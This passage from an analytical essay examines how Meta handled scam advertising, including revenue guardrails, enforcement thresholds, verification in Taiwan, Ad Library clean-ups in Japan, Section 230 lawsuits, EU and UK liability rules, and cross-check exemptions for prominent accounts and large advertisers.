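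The revenue limit would have been very tight as a hard limit, because it was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned from the legally riskier scam ads in half a year. On the invented platform, where every advertiser pays the same, a limit of 0.15% of revenue would allow the platform to ban only 15 advertisers, whereas it would have to ban 155 even at the 0.95 threshold.

The $135 million also had to cover revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. If 97% of the blocked revenue came from scams, matching the accuracy of the 0.95 threshold on the invented platform, the team could remove about $131 million of scam ads. At the 0.60 threshold's accuracy of 73%, it could remove only about $98 million. A team with this kind of limit will catch the most fraud by acting only where it is most certain. A revenue guardrail can therefore produce a high threshold even if nobody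 decided to set one.

It is reasonable to limit how much honest business a fraud team may block, but such a limit should count only revenue from honest ads. Meta also counted revenue from scam ads, so the team used up its allowance when it correctly blocked scams as well as when it blocked honest ads by mistake.

Meta's targets give Stone's denial some support. Cutting the share of revenue from banned ads by 2.8 percentage points within about a year looks very hard if the team that vets advertisers can remove only 0.15% of revenue in half a year. The limit may have been soft, as Stone said, or it may have applied to Meta's net loss. When Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser can take the space, so the company loses only the difference between the two prices. In the auction example, replacing the first scammer with the honest shop cost Meta $1, not $8. Under a net limit of $135 million,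 the team could therefore have removed scam ads worth several times that amount. Reuters doesn't specify whether the limit was gross or net.

### What a 95% rule would imply about costs

In the threshold formula, 95% is the most profitable threshold if wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs the company 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one. The cost of keeping the fraudster is the net cost, after subtracting what the fraudster pays. If each advertiser brings in 100, a 95% threshold implies the following:

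| Further cost of banning an honest advertiser (G) | Implied cost of approving a fraudster (L) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 105 |
| 50 | 108 |
| 500 | 132 |
| 2,000 | 211 |

So if Meta chose the 95% threshold purely to maximise profit, a fraudulent advertiser costs Meta only slightly more than the advertiser pays, unless wrongly banning an advertiser does Meta a lot of damage beyond the lost revenue.

The leaked estimates suggest an even lower cost if only penalties matter. Even if Meta had to pay the full $1 billion every year, that would be only about $14 for every $100 it earned from the legally riskier scam ads. If Meta followed the formula, it would then never ban anyone. Meta does ban advertisers, so it must consider other costs or care about something besides profit. Stone pointed to two such costs when he said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on the platform. In *Former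 Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, similarly argues that advertising becomes less effective for every advertiser if people stop trusting it.

The inferred ratio of 19 to 1 is uncertain, though, because it requires a calibrated score, and Reuters doesn't report whether Meta's was. If only 70% of the advertisers at the 0.95 cut-off were really fraudulent, the ratio would be about 2.3 to 1. With G at 50, the implied cost of approving a fraudster would be 164 instead of 108.

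The formula also assumes that a ban keeps a fraudster out, but banned fraudsters can often sign up again with a new account. Suppose approving a fraudster costs the company 1,000, which makes the best threshold 0.14. If nine in ten banned fraudsters return immediately, while honest firms banned by mistake stay away, a ban prevents only a tenth of the damage and the best threshold rises to 0.63. Some of Meta's caution about banning advertisers could therefore reflect how easy its bans were to evade. Meta was partly responsible for that because it didn't check most advertisers' identities.

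Penalty bids complicate the inference further, because Meta was choosing between banning advertisers and charging them more. Reuters does not report how Meta chose the 95% threshold. The guardrail is better evidence that money affected enforcement, because it was explicitly about revenue.

### The crackdown in China

Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have stopped many more banned ads than it did. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these companies rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the 2024 revenue, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

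In 2023, Meta stopped verifying new Chinese advertising agencies because of the "high harm" they caused. In 2024, it created an anti-fraud team for China, and the share of its China revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9% during the second half of that year.

Late in 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work. The reason given in a document was an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also lifted the freeze on new agencies to "unlock" revenue. The newly verified agencies brought in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze before the end of 2024.

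In February 2025, managers gave up on bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16% of China revenue. At 2024 sales, the difference between 9% and 16% is about $1.3 billion a year.

Stone disputed Reuters' account of these decisions. He said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it to disband. In a post that Lazarus quotes, Stone described the pivot as an instruction to "redouble efforts to fight frauds and scams globally, not just from specific markets". He later told Reuters that Meta had dropped its goal for China so it could focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

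Some of that may be true. Meta may have moved staff from China to countries where the scams did more damage per ad. But moving staff doesn't explain why it let in new agencies it had been keeping out because of the harm they caused. The document on that decision mentions revenue.

Enforcement probably had a substantial effect, since the share roughly halved when Meta tried harder and rose most of the way back within months of the team's closure. The timing doesn't prove that disbanding the team caused the rebound, because scammers adapt and Stone said that scams were rising across the internet.

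### Why agency ads stayed up

Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of about 10%. These agencies recruit smaller ones, which deal with the advertisers, so Meta often doesn't know whose ads it is running. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the problem, warned that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were encouraging corruption in this market.

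Under one of those policies, when the software flagged an ad from a top agency, the ad kept running until a person had reviewed it, which might take days or never happen. The software often took down flagged ads from ordinary accounts immediately. Meta called the delay "mistake prevention", and its cross-check programme gave prominent Facebook users similar protection. Human review prevents some wrongful removals, but according to one document, the extra time was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

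Horwitz tested the system by placing ads that promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He told three resellers of agency accounts that he intended to break Meta's rules, and all of them took his business. Meta approved the ads within about 20 minutes and showed them to more than 20,000 people, and its AI tools offered to write more enticing versions. Stone said that Meta was reviewing its partner programme and would investigate how agency accounts had reached resellers outside China. This was a single small campaign, so it doesn't show how often such ads get through, but it does confirm that an advertiser could use resold agency accounts to run them.

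In May 2025, Meta's staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had generated $28 million from rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with the agency protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled those accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

The enforcement team proposed closing a small group of accounts that brought in $2.8 million of the $28 million, but first wanted to check that the colleagues responsible for advertising growth didn't object. Stone said the numbers in the document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

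Leathern suggests measuring how often each agency's ads break the rules and dropping the worst agencies. A few months before the May review, Meta had tried the milder step of paying less commission to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Stone said Meta had cut off some agencies in the past. But the exchange in May shows that at least some employees considered the largest partners too valuable to punish, even when there was evidence of abuse.

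### Whether scam ads have declined since

Meta's main evidence of progress is that people report fewer scam ads. Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that reports had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months. A month later, Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) put the fall at more than 50% in 15 months.

A drop that large probably reflects some real improvement, but it could also mean that people have stopped reporting scams. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports concerned messages rather than ads, but someone who hears nothing back from one report is less likely to file another. Platformer also questions how much a fall in reports proves when Meta fails to act on so many.

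Meta also said that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% doesn't account for scam ads that Meta never caught. The total is ambiguous too, since it would rise if Meta's detection improved or if scammers submitted more ads. The same problem affects Platformer's comparison with Google, which removed 415 million scam ads in 2024. An internal Meta review from April 2025 is more informative. Meta's staff looked at online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade, and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

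Outsiders were still finding large numbers of scams in 2025. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), reports from one Lithuanian organisation, Debunk.org, led Meta to remove 26,255 pages. Debunk.org estimated that these pages had about 5.9 million ads between them. That is equivalent to nearly 4% of Meta's annual total, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same kinds of advertising.

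The lawsuits of 2026 draw heavily on documents that Reuters had already described, so they add less new evidence than one might expect from their number. Santa Clara County makes a more serious allegation, that Meta can adjust the amount of scam advertising to hit revenue targets. The Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* reports that the complaint alleges this only "on information and belief", which means that the county believes it without claiming direct knowledge. Stone replied that the suit relies on reporting that "distorts our motives".

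The European Commission has also investigated Meta's scam ads. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) describes millions of scam ads that received billions of views in the EU. The Commission believes that Meta did too little to detect fake accounts posting scam ads in bulk and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. Meta can still contest these findings.

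Meta regularly estimates what share of views on Facebook goes to nudity or violent content. A similar estimate for scam ads, made the same way each year, would be much better evidence than counts of reports and removals. Meta has promised more comprehensive data on fraud in future reports.

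## When governments made missed scam ads costly

Meta expected to pay far less in penalties for scam ads than it earned from them. In 2024, Taiwan's regulators threatened fines large enough to outweigh the revenue from scam ads there, and Meta began checking the identity of every advertiser in Taiwan. It has resisted doing the same worldwide. US law protects the company from most claims by scam victims.

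### Taiwan's threat

Advertiser verification means checking who an advertiser is before running its ads. It makes bans harder to evade, because a fraudster who has to prove their identity can't sign up again with just a new email address. Meta has required an identity document and a confirmed US address for American political ads since 2018, but it doesn't check most other advertisers.

In 2023, after a surge in ads for fake investments, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but didn't fix the problem to the government's satisfaction. In 2024, according to internal documents cited in Reuters articles republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, regulators demanded that Meta verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. A new anti-fraud law took effect on 31 July 2024, and the government soon applied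 it to four foreign advertising platforms, as Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* explains.

Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. This seems plausible. Ads that broke Meta's rules on deception and banned products brought in $342 million a year, about 18% of its advertising revenue in Taiwan, which implies a total of about $1.9 billion. Fines for 10,600 ads would have equaled that total. Taiwan News reports that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam ads there in the first quarter of 2025.

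Meta complied. When Horwitz placed his test ads in November 2025, Meta's system blocked him from showing them in Taiwan or in Singapore, which also requires verification. It accepted them for the US, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil.

The fines that Taiwan actually imposed in 2025 were much smaller than the threat. The Taipei Times (2025) reported the first in May, and the Taipei Times and Taipei Times covered two more that summer:

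| Date | Offence | Fine | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Not disclosing who was behind an ad (2 cases) | $33,000 | $17,000 |
| June | Not disclosing who was behind an ad (23 cases) | $502,000 | $22,000 |
| August | Not removing false ads within 24 hours (77 ads) | $82,000 | $1,100 |

These fines were for different offences, so we can't infer from them what Taiwan would have charged for an unverified scam ad. But the year's total, about $590,000 according to the government, was less than 0.2% of what Meta had been earning from rule-breaking ads in Taiwan. Meta therefore seems to have responded to the fines it might face rather than those it paid.

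The form of the penalty also mattered. Under the threshold formula, a fine of $180,000 per missed scam ad would push the best threshold close to zero, so a platform would have to turn away nearly every advertiser. But Meta could avoid this fine more cheaply by checking advertisers' identities, without changing its fraud threshold. A scammer who passed the identity check could presumably still advertise.

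### Why the estimates of success differ

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulations had cut investment scam ads by 96% and scam ads impersonating people by 94% over the past year. Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29% in the places that required it.

Both could be right, because Meta was estimating the immediate effect of verification alone. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and begun fining platforms for slow removals. The ministry's figures also cover only the two kinds of scam the government was pursuing hardest. Some scammers may have switched to other scams, such as fake health products, which would lower the ministry's numbers without protecting anyone.

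A rough calculation suggests that we shouldn't expect verification alone to achieve much more than Meta's 29% drop, because verified advertisers run scams too. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Suppose that 20% of unverified ads and 10% of verified ads are bad, and that 45% of ads are unverified, which was the unverified share of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024. Then 14.5% of all ads are bad. If verified advertisers take over all the space, this falls to 10%, a drop of 31%. The close match with Meta's result may be a coincidence, since the unverified share in Taiwan could have been quite different.

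Scammers also kept trying to run ads. The Taiwanese government's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026) reports that Meta proactively removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That number is compatible with a 96% fall in the scam ads people saw if Meta caught most of the removed ads early, but it suggests that the improvement depends on continued enforcement.

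### Where the blocked ads went

An advertiser on Meta can target several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its algorithms showed them more often in the advertiser's other target countries. "Revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," according to one document from March 2025, and "this would go for harm as well".

This makes Taiwan less useful as a natural experiment. Normally, we would compare it with similar places that didn't change their rules, but those places were receiving Taiwan's rejected ads. Suppose a scam campaign would get 200 views in Taiwan and 800 elsewhere. If Meta blocks it in Taiwan and reroutes every view, views in Taiwan fall by 100% and views elsewhere rise by 25%, to 1,000. Comparing the two would make the rule look even more effective than Taiwan's drop alone would suggest, although the total number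 of views hadn't changed.

Reuters doesn't report what share of the ads moved. Verification must have stopped some scams, because an advertiser who targets only Taiwan can't move its ads elsewhere. But Meta recouped much of the revenue it lost, so a national rule costs it less than one would expect from the drop in local scam ads.

The arrangement may not last. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that if one country's rules worsened fraud in others, regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. Stone couldn't say whether Zuckerberg had received the notes.

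### The price of verifying everyone

Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to implement and up to 4.8% of total revenue in lost business. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the lost business would be up to $7.9 billion, bringing the total to as much as $9.9 billion. Meta's staff believed they could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks.

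Only part of the 4.8% should count as a cost of being careful. Meta was already planning to cut the share of its revenue from banned ads by 4.3 percentage points by 2027, and some of the advertisers that verification drove away would be the ones running those ads. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Verification would also drive away some honest businesses that couldn't or wouldn't complete the check, and their losses are a real cost.

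A smaller commercial worry for Meta's managers was that fewer businesses would buy its verification badge if everybody had to be verified. The badge comes with better customer support and costs up to $349.99 a month.

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and had verified more than 90% of them by 2025. Meta's policy staff planned to follow by announcing universal verification in the first half of 2025, partly so that Meta could set its own timetable and definitions, but they postponed the announcement and later cancelled it. Meta instead adopted a position described in the documents as "reactive only", meaning that it would verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it.

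The documents also contain a "playbook" for delaying such laws. About a year before Meta expects regulation, it offers a voluntary scheme and asks for time for the scheme to work. Six months later, it requires verification for "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still insists on verifying all advertisers, Meta asks for an extension. In Hong Kong, its staff helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a lobbyist reported that the final text required nothing new of Meta. The regulators said they had no power to impose verification anyway.

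Stone denied that Meta tries to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside more effective tools, which fits the 29% estimate. He also said 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified, up from 55% in 2024. That is substantial progress, but the remaining advertisers probably account for a disproportionate share of the fraud.

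### The Ad Library searches in Japan

Meta avoided a verification law in Japan. In 2024, the Japanese government was angry about fake investment schemes and AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta's staff noticed that officials were checking the company's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms.

The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Facebook and Instagram. One stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 scam ads a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator publicly welcomed the decline, and Japan didn't introduce the rules that Meta feared.

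Meta then extended the method to other countries, compiling lists of keywords that regulators might use. It also made the library show only active ads by default and rescreen every ad that appeared in a new search.

Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta did remove the ads. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He is right that each deletion protected people, but deleting the ads that officials find can make the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the officials' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, officials see a fall of 100%, while the total number of scam ads has fallen by 5%.

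A regulator could avoid being misled by drawing a random sample of ads, weighted by how many people saw them, without telling Meta which ads it chose. The engineers in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings without warning for the same reason.

### Section 230 and paid ads

Victims could in principle make missed scam ads expensive by suing. In the US, the main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law under which online services aren't treated as the publishers of information that others provide. Courts have widely applied it to paid ads since Goddard v. Google in 2009, according to Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. Section 230 doesn't protect companies from federal criminal prosecution.

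Meta's *Defendant’s Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed against the Consumer Federation of America, argues that Facebook is an online service, that other people created the ads, and that the lawsuit blames Meta for not removing them, which is a publisher's decision. Meta adds that knowing an ad was fraudulent would make no difference to its liability. If that is right, an advertiser that Meta's software rates 94% likely to be a scammer creates no more liability than one it rates 1% likely.

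There is a good reason not to base liability on what a website knew. If a complaint were enough to make a website liable, the website might delete whatever anyone complained about, including much lawful speech. This is a serious danger for ordinary posts, because a site earns very little from each one and has little reason to defend it. I expect the problem to be smaller for ads, because the platform loses revenue whenever it removes one over an unfounded complaint.

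### Ads that Meta's software helped to write

A company loses the protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. In Bouck v. Meta, investors argued that Meta had done so. They had seen ads in which a Bank of America executive seemed to endorse a WhatsApp trading group that promised daily returns of 30% to 40%. The group steered them into a Chinese penny stock. Its price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week, then fell to 15 cents after the market learned that insiders were selling. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

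In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case because the investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the ads. On the same day, he dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, in which two financial advisers complained that Meta's algorithms had spread ads misusing their likenesses. He regarded the algorithms as neutral tools and held that only the scammers were responsible for the deception.

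Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think he drew the line in the wrong place. They argue that a generative tool is neutral too, because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. But a generative tool can add new false claims to a scammer's idea, which a tool for choosing an audience does not do. When Horwitz tested Meta's software, it suggested the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of a "steady weekly income", neither of which he had asked for.

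Seeborg also rejected Meta's defence that it hadn't known about the fraud because software rather than a person had reviewed the ads. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises him for not explaining when a machine's finding counts as a company's knowledge. If a high risk score counts as knowledge, a company that charges a suspect more instead of banning them has created evidence against itself, and might prefer not to calculate the score at all.

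In June, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the investors' case but did not bar them from suing again (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction*, 2026). A federal law bars class actions that use state law to claim that false statements led people to buy certain securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case under this law. In July, another judge dismissed two similar cases, which involved nearly $30 million in losses according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

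The securities law wouldn't block a case about fake medicine. A suit by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose likeness scammers used to promote fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes, has also survived Section 230, and Meta must now hand over evidence. But Goldman considers the Forrest and Bouck rulings on Section 230 outliers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* that the advisers in Suddeth have since dropped their claims about the ads and now complain only about impersonation in WhatsApp chats.

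### Promises in the terms of service

The other route is to sue Meta for breaking its own terms. In 2021, those terms said Meta would "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct. In Calise v. Meta, users who lost money to scam ads argue that this was a contract. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2024 that Section 230 doesn't cover such a claim, because the duty comes from Meta's promise and not from its role as a publisher. Judge Jeffrey White let the contract claims go ahead in September 2025.

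Meta has appealed. According to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), it argues that it never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, and that the terms merely warn people that their own posts might be removed. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), written for several consumer groups, replies that a reasonable person would read "will" as a commitment. Judges disagree on this too. In Bouck, Seeborg found the terms expressed only an aspiration.

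Even if the users win, the effect on scam ads might be small, because companies could rewrite their terms to promise less instead of screening ads more strictly. In the version of its terms that Meta cites against the Consumer Federation, the company says it "may" take appropriate action.

### Suits by governments and consumer groups

Four other cases rely mainly on consumer protection law. They accuse Meta of misleading people about how safe its platforms are:

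| Plaintiff | Filed | Latest reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Virgin Islands | December 2025 | Meta seeking dismissal and a halt to the exchange of evidence (September 2026) |
| Consumer Federation of America | April 2026, Washington, DC | Meta sought dismissal in June; the Federation opposed it in July |
| Santa Clara County, California | May 2026 | Filed |
| Rhode Island | October 2026 | Filed |

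The Virgin Islands case also concerns harm to children (Simon, 2026, *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement*). Meta settled similar claims by US states for about $18 billion in August 2026, but that agreement doesn't resolve the territory's case, including its claims about scams.

Meta argues that Section 230 covers these claims too, because a court would have to examine which ads Meta removed to decide whether it lied about fighting scams. Courts have dismissed some similar claims against Google and the dating app Grindr for this reason. In the Consumer Federation's case, Meta also points out that users agreed to bring any dispute in California. The Federation responds that Meta wants "sweeping immunity, but that is not the law", as quoted in MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

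I think the Federation has the stronger policy argument, whatever the courts decide. A company can avoid this kind of liability by describing its enforcement accurately, without removing a single ad.

Rhode Island's case could change Meta's incentives the most if it succeeds. Stanciuc reports that the state wants Meta to pay a penalty for each violation and return its profits from the ads. Both amounts would grow with the number of scams Meta lets through, whereas a company can budget for a single settlement of a predictable size.

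### Europe's larger penalties

The European Union can already fine Meta far more than the $1 billion in penalties it anticipated. The maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. The European Commission formally asked Meta for information about scam ads in 2025, when a spokesman told Reuters there were "doubts about compliance". The preliminary findings described in the previous section followed on 3 December 2026.

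In November 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new payments law that goes further. A bank that refunds a fraud victim could recover the money from a platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. The platform's liability would depend on whether it knew about the content, which Meta considers irrelevant under Section 230.

Such a rule gives platforms a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to search for scams themselves. Taiwanese police told legislators in 2025 that Meta removed posts only after being notified, and that officers were stuck in an "endless loop" of monitoring and reporting.

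One internal analysis estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost Meta up to $9.3 billion, close to the $9.9 billion that universal verification might cost in its first year. The comparison is rough because Reuters doesn't say what period the $9.3 billion covers, but liability on this scale could make verification worthwhile even for a company that cared only about profit.

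### Britain charges the banks

Britain has put the cost on banks instead. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so both have a reason to look for suspicious accounts. In the US, a customer who authorised the payment usually has little right to a refund.

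The rule has helped victims recover more of their money. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 86% of eligible losses in its first three months, compared with roughly two-thirds of losses in 2023, although the earlier figure also includes cases that the new rule wouldn't cover. Its effect on fraud itself is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but the amount stolen rose by 12%.

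Neither figure includes the legitimate payments that banks held up. The threshold formula predicts more of these when banks have to cover the loss, because they should then stop payments at a lower probability of fraud. Since late 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. A wrongful delay of that length could be expensive for someone buying a house, and anyone judging the rule would need to know how often it happens.

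Banks also have to act after the victim has already decided to pay. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, and Lloyds told American Banker that 68% of the frauds its customers report now start on Meta's platforms. Lloyds can stop a transfer but can't take down the ad, and the refund rule doesn't charge Meta for leaving it up.

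## Special treatment for valuable accounts: Facebook's cross-check and Match.com's fraud flags

A company can apply the same threshold to everyone and still favour its most valuable customers, by changing what happens after its software flags a post or account. For years, Facebook left flagged posts from selected accounts online until a person had reviewed them. According to US regulators, the dating site Match.com held back messages from suspected fraudsters when the recipient was a paying subscriber, but notified non-subscribers that someone was interested and suggested they pay to find out who.

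Exempting an account can be sensible if wrongly blocking it would do unusual damage. An exemption is much harder to defend if it mainly protects the company's income, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

### How cross-check worked

When Facebook's software flags an ordinary user's post as breaking the rules, the post usually comes down immediately. If the user is on a cross-check list, the post stays up while people review it. Meta later added a second track, which selects posts for extra review based on their content rather than their author.

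The public learned how large the system was in September 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* recounts that the Wall Street Journal's Jeff Horwitz described cross-check in the first of a series of articles, using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook. The company had started cross-check as a quality check on penalties against celebrities, politicians and journalists. By the time of the article, it covered nearly six million people, according to Pixel Envy's *Nearly Six Million High-Profile Facebook Users Are Effectively Exempt From Platform Rules*. They were only about 0.2% of Facebook's three billion users, but many had very large audiences.

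Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 review in which Facebook's own staff found that favouritism was widespread and "not publicly defensible". They wrote that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences". Facebook had told the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program* (Hou, 2021) reports that the Board publicly rebuked the company for this in October 2021.

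### What the Oversight Board found

Facebook asked the Oversight Board to examine cross-check, and the Board published its opinion in December 2022. The Board's summary, *Meta’s cross-check program*, concludes that the system "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights, the purpose Meta had given for it. Business partners and government leaders had a clear route onto the cross-check lists, while journalists and civil society groups did not.

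People on the lists got two advantages, one of which was more time before Meta decided about their posts. Meta told the Board that these decisions took more than five days on average. The Verge Today (2022) reports that Meta aimed to decide within 12 hours to five days, but that the US average was about 12 days and one decision took 222 days.

Delays this long defeat much of the purpose of removing a post, because most people who see it do so early. Suppose a post gets half of its remaining views each day. Removing it after 12 hours would prevent 71% of its views, and removing it after five days would prevent 3%.

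Reviewers also applied the rules more carefully to cross-checked posts. They could consider context and apply exceptions, while an ordinary user's post was much less likely to reach anyone with that power. The Board therefore called Meta's claim that the same policies applied to everybody misleading, according to Fortune (2022).

In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta defends cross-check as a system built to prevent wrongful removals. These are a real problem, since Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and the Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. But Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its usual ones, so even after years of running the system, it apparently couldn't show that cross-check reduced mistakes.

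### When an account deserves more protection

A large audience is a weaker reason for leaving flagged posts up than it seems. When an account has a million followers, many people miss a post that Facebook wrongly removes, but just as many could see a harmful post that it leaves up. In the threshold formula from the first section, multiplying the revenue and both kinds of cost by 1,000 doesn't change the best threshold.

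The value of a correct decision does change. If each mistake does 1,000 times as much damage, it makes sense to pay for a fast review by an expert. But Meta could hide the post during that review.

A better reason for leaving the post up is that the software may be unusually unreliable for certain accounts. In its reply to the Board, Meta gives the example of reputable publishers whose frequent posting sets off its spam classifier. It exempts some of them from spam enforcement and calls this a "technical correction". Another good reason is that a wrongful removal may do damage that restoring the post can't undo, for instance if a candidate's last statement before an election disappears until after the vote.

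An advertiser's large budget can raise the most profitable threshold, even though a fraud would hurt its victims just as much. On the invented platform, that threshold was 0.14 when a missed fraudster cost the company 1,000. If wrongly blocking a valuable advertiser costs the platform a further 2,000 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 0.70.

### Which recommendations Meta adopted

The Board made 32 recommendations. By its own classification, Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 in part, said it would study one, and refused five.

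Meta promised to clear the backlog of posts from listed accounts and to publish how many accounts benefit from technical corrections. It said it would continue to remove "extremely high severity" posts before the extra review and would explore other options for less severe ones. In the track that selects posts by content, the previous decision stands if the extra review takes too long. Meta said it would explore doing the same for listed accounts when volumes surge, which would prevent a backlog from keeping a flagged post online indefinitely.

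Meta was less willing to change how it treated commercial accounts. It agreed to keep lists based purely on business interests apart from those based on the public interest "wherever possible", but said the two were hard to distinguish. Its legal and partnerships teams decide who qualifies for three of the six list categories.

The Board also wanted commercial partners to lose their protection if they frequently broke the rules. Meta said that repeated violations would lead it to audit an account's eligibility sooner but would not by themselves remove the account from the list, because a later enforcement mistake could still be especially severe "for the community or Meta's business interests". Meta thus admitted fairly directly that revenue can keep an account on the list despite its violations.

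Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly because it feared that bad actors would target them and that false reports would increase. This is a serious worry for a human rights activist but less convincing for a multinational company, whose accounts are already obvious targets.

Cross-check still exists, although Meta renamed its list-based part in 2024. In March 2025, Meta's teams asked the Board about extending coverage to more users. That could make the system fairer, but it would lengthen the queue unless Meta added reviewers.

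### Exemptions for large advertisers

In January 2025, the Financial Times described internal documents from 2023 about similar protections for advertisers. According to Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers*, Meta exempted accounts that spent more than $1,500 a day (about $550,000 a year) from automatic moderation and sent their ads to human reviewers instead. MediaPost quotes a document in which Meta called these accounts "P95 spenders" and said they would "eventually" go to manual review. The name appears to refer to the top 5% of advertisers by spending.

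According to GRIP's *Meta defends using "guardrails" to protect its high spending advertisers*, Meta said that the guardrails were already public knowledge and that big spenders do not get free rein. The company said the guardrails were meant to prevent incorrect flags.

This argument has some merit if large advertisers are mostly well-known brands, because a flag on a brand with a long, clean record is more likely to be wrong. But high spending alone doesn't show that an advertiser has such a record. A profitable scammer can also spend $1,500 a day on ads, and the leaked documents on scam ads showed that some high-value accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta blocking them.

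The $1,500 spending threshold also tracks Meta's potential loss from a wrongful block much better than the advertiser's. A block could ruin a small shop that spends $50 a day, while a multinational could move its budget to television for a week.

### Match.com's fraud flags

Match.com let people create free profiles, but they had to subscribe to read messages. When someone wrote to a non-subscriber, Match automatically sent an email such as "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you", with an invitation to subscribe.

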